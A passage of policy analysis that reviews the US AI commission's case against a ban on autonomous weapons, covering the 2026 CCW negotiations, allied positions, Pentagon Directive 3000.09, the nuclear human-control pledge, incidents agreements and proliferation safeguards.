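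At the CCW expert group's last session in September 2026, the United States and Russia also both proposed late changes and deletions to a draft text that a majority supported, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months in favour of something closer to guidelines. The United States formally approached at least six countries for support. Human Rights Watch thought the report the group finally adopted did not fully reflect the group's progress.

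States then had to decide at the convention's review conference in November whether to begin negotiating a treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes the position the United States set out beforehand in a working paper of 4 November, which proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that governments can update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratified it. Only the last argument is close to the commission's strategic one. The United States also repeated the humanitarian case that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

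The conference opened on 16 November, but Russia stalled it in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, as it announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

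*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of it in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and somebody had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the chair's screen showed a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

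At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The majority had already stopped insisting that the instrument be binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

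Accounts differ on who was to blame for the weak result. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Arab News, attributes it to Russian opposition. Løvold also blames the United States, because it weakened the text during the week and because the majority made its concessions to win over both governments. However, the specific objections Løvold describes from the last night came from Russia.

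China's position at the conference is less clear. It accepted the final decision, which it could have blocked, and Løvold does not name China among the obstacles. But because Russia refused, China never had to choose between accepting and vetoing the word "negotiate". Its behavior is consistent with either wanting a treaty or being happy to let Russia stop one.

Russia has behaved like a rival that refuses to join, not like the one the commission describes, which signs and cheats. A government that considered its promises worthless would have little reason to spend a night arguing over a verb. Russia may have had other motives, such as denying its critics a standard to cite against it, and a veto in the CCW is easy to use. Still, if refusal is the main danger, an entry condition protects the United States better than the commission suggests.

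### The allies

The commission warned that a ban could reduce interoperability, the ability of allied forces to fight together. A ban would probably forbid its members to help anyone use the prohibited weapons. If Germany joined and the United States did not, a German officer at a joint headquarters might be unable to plan an attack by American autonomous drones, and a German base might be unable to store them. In an endnote, the commission compared this concern to earlier American worries about the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

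The Convention on Cluster Munitions suggests that a split between the United States and its allies would be manageable. Britain, France and Germany joined the convention and the United States did not, yet NATO has continued to operate. The convention expressly allows members to take part in military operations with states outside it. A ban on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause, although it would have to cover more operations if autonomy spread through most of the American arsenal. In the commission's scenario, allies join the ban and the United States does not, so American refusal would contribute to the split as much as the treaty would.

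In the same endnote, the commission states that, as of March 2021, no country that had a mutual defense agreement with the United States had expressed support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Taken literally, this was doubtful even then, because Dastin and Dave had named Brazil among the thirty countries that wanted a ban, and Brazil and the United States both belong to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual defense pact for the Americas. The commission probably meant NATO and the Pacific alliances.

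Many NATO members have since moved toward supporting a treaty. In September 2025, Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* lists sixteen NATO members, half the alliance, including France, Germany, Italy, Norway and Spain. OPB reported that by November 2026, France, Germany and Italy were among at least fifty states asking for a strict timetable for binding rules. Turkey, also in NATO, supported the American preference for something like guidelines.

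The commission was therefore right that the subject could divide the allies. Its endnote no longer fairly describes their positions, although the treaty these governments are asking for would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, rather than ban them all.

The division could become more serious if governments give up on the CCW. The chair of the expert group told Le Poidevin in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. No single state could veto such a treaty, but the United States and Russia could ignore it, and each ally would have to decide whether to join without them. An ally's willingness to negotiate inside the CCW doesn't reliably predict that decision. Finland, for example, was among the 42 countries that expressed such willingness in September 2025, but it left the landmine treaty in January 2026.

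## What the commission proposed in place of a treaty, and what came of it

In place of a treaty, the commission relied on the Pentagon to keep American autonomous weapons safe and lawful. Its second judgment was that existing procedures were "capable of ensuring" that the United States would field reliable weapons and use them lawfully. For other countries' weapons, it proposed a nuclear pledge, talks with Moscow and Beijing, standards agreed with allies, and research.

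### The Pentagon's own rules

Pentagon lawyers must review every new American weapon for compliance with the law of war, and Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomous ones. Under the 2012 version, in force when NSCAI reported, designers had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development began and again before the armed forces received it. If engineers changed how a weapon operated, they had to test it again. Some weapons, including supervised missile defences such as Phalanx, are exempt from the senior approvals.

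The directive does not ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare reports that many people inside and outside the Pentagon have believed it does. It also does not define "appropriate". That flexibility suited the commission, which wanted human control to vary with the circumstances, but it leaves designers without a clear minimum level of control.

The commission's evidence that these procedures work is thin. It wrote that the ICRC had "lauded the strength and transparency" of American legal reviews. The passage it quoted only names the United States among eight countries that had a review mechanism and had given the ICRC the relevant documents. That passage is from a footnote in a 2006 guide, published six years before the directive. Lawfare quotes a Congressional Research Service report which found that, as of 2019, no weapon was "known to have gone through" the senior approvals.

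That could be a sign of restraint. Four days after the report came out, the Washington think tank CNAS held a discussion of it (*Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued there that the best evidence of the US military's caution was what it had deployed, which did not include "a lot of wild stuff". The moderator, Paul Scharre, disclosed that he and Horowitz had both been consultants to the commission. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that the second judgment is easy to misread. It means that checks exist which would stop an unlawful weapon, but many of the people she had spoken to that week took it to mean that lawful ones were on the way. Horowitz thought that whether people accepted the judgment depended on whether they believed in the system.

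By January 2023 Horowitz was running the Pentagon office that revised the directive, and he told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The revision, the Department of Defense's current *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, did specify that a modified weapon needs new approval when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. A drone approved for hunting radars in a desert would need another review before it could be used to hunt trucks in a suburb.

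The deputy secretary of defense can waive either approval, or both, "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense noted. Such needs arise in war, and the commission itself expected competition to push states to field untested systems. Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

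Outsiders cannot tell whether the American review policy has ever stopped a weapon. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The commission had complained that the equivalent Russian and Chinese processes were secret, "if they exist at all". The American process differs in that anyone can read and criticise the policy.

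### A directive due for replacement

The new version that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due on 3 September. By early December no new text appeared to be public, so it is unclear whether the two senior approvals will remain. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under this order, an official could reasonably treat a second senior approval as either a safeguard or an unnecessary barrier.

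In a 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the dangers to American troops (Gallego 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an enemy might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get a host country to close its bases to US forces.

The Pentagon has meanwhile been reorganising to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it operating by October 2027. The department's independent testing office, however, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), which also describes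 a bill that would give the office more work.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished that bill, its draft of the annual defense policy law, on 10 June. It would write the existing review process into law. It would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. Most of this text came from Democrats, and Republicans on the committee accepted it. The draft still has to pass both chambers.

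The commission's second judgment was about "existing" procedures, meaning those of March 2021, and a president can replace them with a short order. Its defenders could reply that an administration can tighten a policy as quickly as it can loosen one, and that rules for a fast-changing technology ought to change. A country can also leave a treaty, but it does so publicly and usually with months of notice, whereas a foreign government that relies on Directive 3000.09 has no say in the next version. The commission's favourable comparison with Russia and China also depends on what that version contains. If Congress passed the committee's text, the comparison would be better supported than it was in 2021.

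### The nuclear pledge

The commission wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to declare the same. This was already American policy, but the commission thought that announcing it would reduce rivals' fear of a surprise attack launched by a machine. The pledge covered only the decision to use the weapons, and the commission was willing to let AI help with early warning, where it might catch false alarms.

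All the speakers on the CNAS panel supported this. Toner called it a "no brainer". Scharre considered it a minimum test, because if rivals would not make even a non-binding statement about nuclear launch, they seemed unlikely to agree to anything more difficult.

The Biden administration carried out the American part of the proposal. Its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which sets out American nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join them.

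China's agreement was a success for the commission's approach, since Chinese participants in unofficial talks had earlier hesitated to say that their government would make such a commitment. But the success was modest, because the two presidents did not define human control or provide any way to check it. A general who had two minutes to approve whatever a computer recommended might count as being in control.

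The American position has since become less clear. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum behind that framework, along with its "associated guidance". The new memorandum's published text does not mention nuclear weapons. The rescission probably reflects a general wish to remove Biden's AI rules, and there is no sign that anyone in Washington wants a machine to launch missiles. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft would make it illegal to use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

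### Why accept one unverifiable promise and reject another

NSCAI recommended this pledge although nobody could verify it, while treating the same weakness as a reason to reject a ban on autonomous weapons.

The two positions are compatible if being deceived would hurt the United States more in one case than in the other. A rival that cheated on a ban could leave the United States facing weapons it had given up. If Russia promised to keep humans in charge of its nuclear forces and secretly automated them, the world would be more dangerous, but the United States would have given up nothing, because it never wanted an automated launch system and would still have its full arsenal. The pledge is therefore worth making if there is any chance that it will influence somebody.

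Toner and Horowitz came close to this argument in a brief exchange at the CNAS panel. Toner compared the nuclear pledge to President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Horowitz replied that Nixon's decision had been easy, because a country with nuclear weapons didn't need biological ones. Toner answered that, likewise, a country with nuclear weapons under human command doesn't need automated ones.

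This is a good defence, but it makes verification insurance, which a state needs more when it has more to lose. The commission would then have to judge each kind of autonomous weapon separately, but Chapter 4 treats them all together.

The defence also assumes that states automate nuclear launch mainly out of fear of each other. In an endnote, the commission conceded that a government might automate launch because its leaders trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. It cited reports that Russia had installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation. The commission acknowledged that a pledge would do little to reassure leaders worried about their own officers, although offering one might expose those leaders to criticism.

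Horowitz thought that unverified agreements could still establish useful norms, as the Biological Weapons Convention had despite violations. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research argued that verification research would take years and that states should not put off reducing risks until it was finished. Vignard was defending voluntary measures of the kind the commission favoured, but supporters of a treaty could use the same argument.

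### Talks, rules of the road and tripwires

The United States and Russia already discussed nuclear weapons and doctrine in a Strategic Security Dialogue. The commission wanted to add AI to that dialogue's agenda and start a similar one with China, which had resisted the idea for nearly a decade. Each side would explain how it expected to use autonomous weapons and where it thought a conventional war might escalate. American officials would also explain why fielding badly tested weapons was dangerous for everyone. Toner would have liked the commission to make that last point more bluntly, since a country that skips testing risks having its weapons "backfire".

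These talks were supposed to lead to an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It was modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after years of collisions and near misses between their navies. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side's vessels, but it did not limit the number or type of ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed a version for autonomous systems in January 2021, and the commission cited their paper.

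An agreement of this kind avoids much of the trouble with a ban. If an unmanned American patrol boat and a Chinese destroyer meet in the South China Sea, a rule might require the boat to keep a certain distance and broadcast that it has no crew. The destroyer's captain can see whether the boat obeys without inspecting its code or settling whether it is fully autonomous. The rule would help prevent accidents in peacetime but do nothing for civilians once a war had started, so it would give supporters of a ban only part of what they want.

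The commission also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which are limits built into a system that stop it from escalating in specified situations until a human intervenes. An autonomous patrol boat, for example, might be free to dodge if someone fired at it but unable to fire back at a crewed ship without permission. Vignard thought that maritime systems were good candidates for tripwires in the near term. Tripwires raise the problem of verification again, because they are software and their owner can remove them. An owner might want to, because an enemy who jammed the boat's radio could shoot at it knowing that it couldn't get permission to fire back.

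Some of these ideas had come to the commission from its critics. On 24 November 2020 its representatives met arms control experts convened by the Arms Control Association. According to Klare, the experts feared that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, a battle could move too fast for people to understand and end in the early use of nuclear weapons. They asked for human control of all nuclear decisions, tripwires in command systems, and talks with Russia and China on these dangers. Klare wrote that the commission adopted all of these "in one form or another".

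Chapter 4 supports this, but it doesn't show how much the meeting mattered, because the commission's own consultants were making similar proposals. Klare was also writing in the association's magazine. The commission adopted the arms control community's concern about escalation but not its other main concern, that autonomous weapons could not be trusted to obey the law.

The commission's preferred measures needed less trust than a treaty would, but they still needed governments willing to meet, and the talks have produced little. Biden and Vladimir Putin restarted the US-Russian dialogue in June 2021, and officials met several times before the United States suspended it over the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. Two months later, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control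 in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. There is no public sign of an autonomous incidents agreement among the three countries.

### Standards with allies

The commission proposed that the United States and its allies draw up standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. It suggested starting from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and eleven principles that the CCW's expert group had agreed in 2019. Allies with common standards could trust each other's weapons in a joint operation, and their example might gradually influence other countries. The commission also said that American officials should use these consultations to bring up the risks to military cooperation that would arise if any ally joined a ban.

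This proposal made the most progress. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised version that November. States that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators not to rely too heavily on the machine, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, adapted for other countries. By the end of 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed the declaration, including most of NATO.

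Russia and China, the countries whose weapons worried the commission, had not endorsed the declaration. Although it was the commission's most successful standard, it is not binding, and governments judge their own compliance. The February version also included the commission's easiest pledge, a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the drafters removed it before November.

American interest in such documents has since declined. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of non-binding principles, but the United States and China declined. Later that year, the United States again argued at the CCW for voluntary guidance instead of a binding protocol. That is consistent with the commission's advice, but other governments may wonder how serious the preference is if the United States won't sign voluntary texts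 either.

The ICRC writers who answered the commission in March 2021 argued that common international limits would serve its own aims. The argument has merit, because the commission wanted weapons that behave predictably and rivals that test them properly, and a standard that only allies accept can't make rivals test their weapons. A binding limit could, if the rivals joined. Russia's conduct at the CCW in 2026 makes that unlikely for now. Vignard had foreseen this difficulty at the CNAS panel, asking what would govern the advanced military powers that stayed out if supporters of a ban left the UN and wrote their own treaty. Voluntary standards are one answer, and they would be useful with or without a treaty.

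### Locks against proliferation

The commission's last proposal was research on keeping autonomous weapons from people who should not have them. It accepted that technical safeguards would not stop a terrorist from assembling a crude weapon out of commercial drone parts and freely available software, and left that problem to intelligence services and the police. For more advanced weapons, it wanted features to prevent unauthorised people from using or reprogramming them. The United States might even share these features with Russia and China.

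The precedent was Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The commission noted that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Toner explained at the CNAS panel that the United States did this because a rogue Soviet officer with a working bomb was a danger to Americans too. Toner thought some advances in making AI reliable might be worth sharing for the same reason.

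The commission's final endnote identified a flaw in the comparison. A lock makes a nuclear bomb harder to steal without making it more destructive, but software that keeps a drone from attacking the wrong target also makes it a better weapon, so giving that software to a rival would improve the rival's forces. The commission did not know whether anyone could invent an AI safeguard that avoided this problem, and recommended deciding case by case. Software is also easier to copy than a bomb. Someone who steals a drone's software may be able to delete the lock and install the rest on as many drones as they can buy.

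No sharing of this kind with Russia or China has become public, and American policy has moved towards protecting the technology instead. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to help companies guard their AI models against theft, and to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on.
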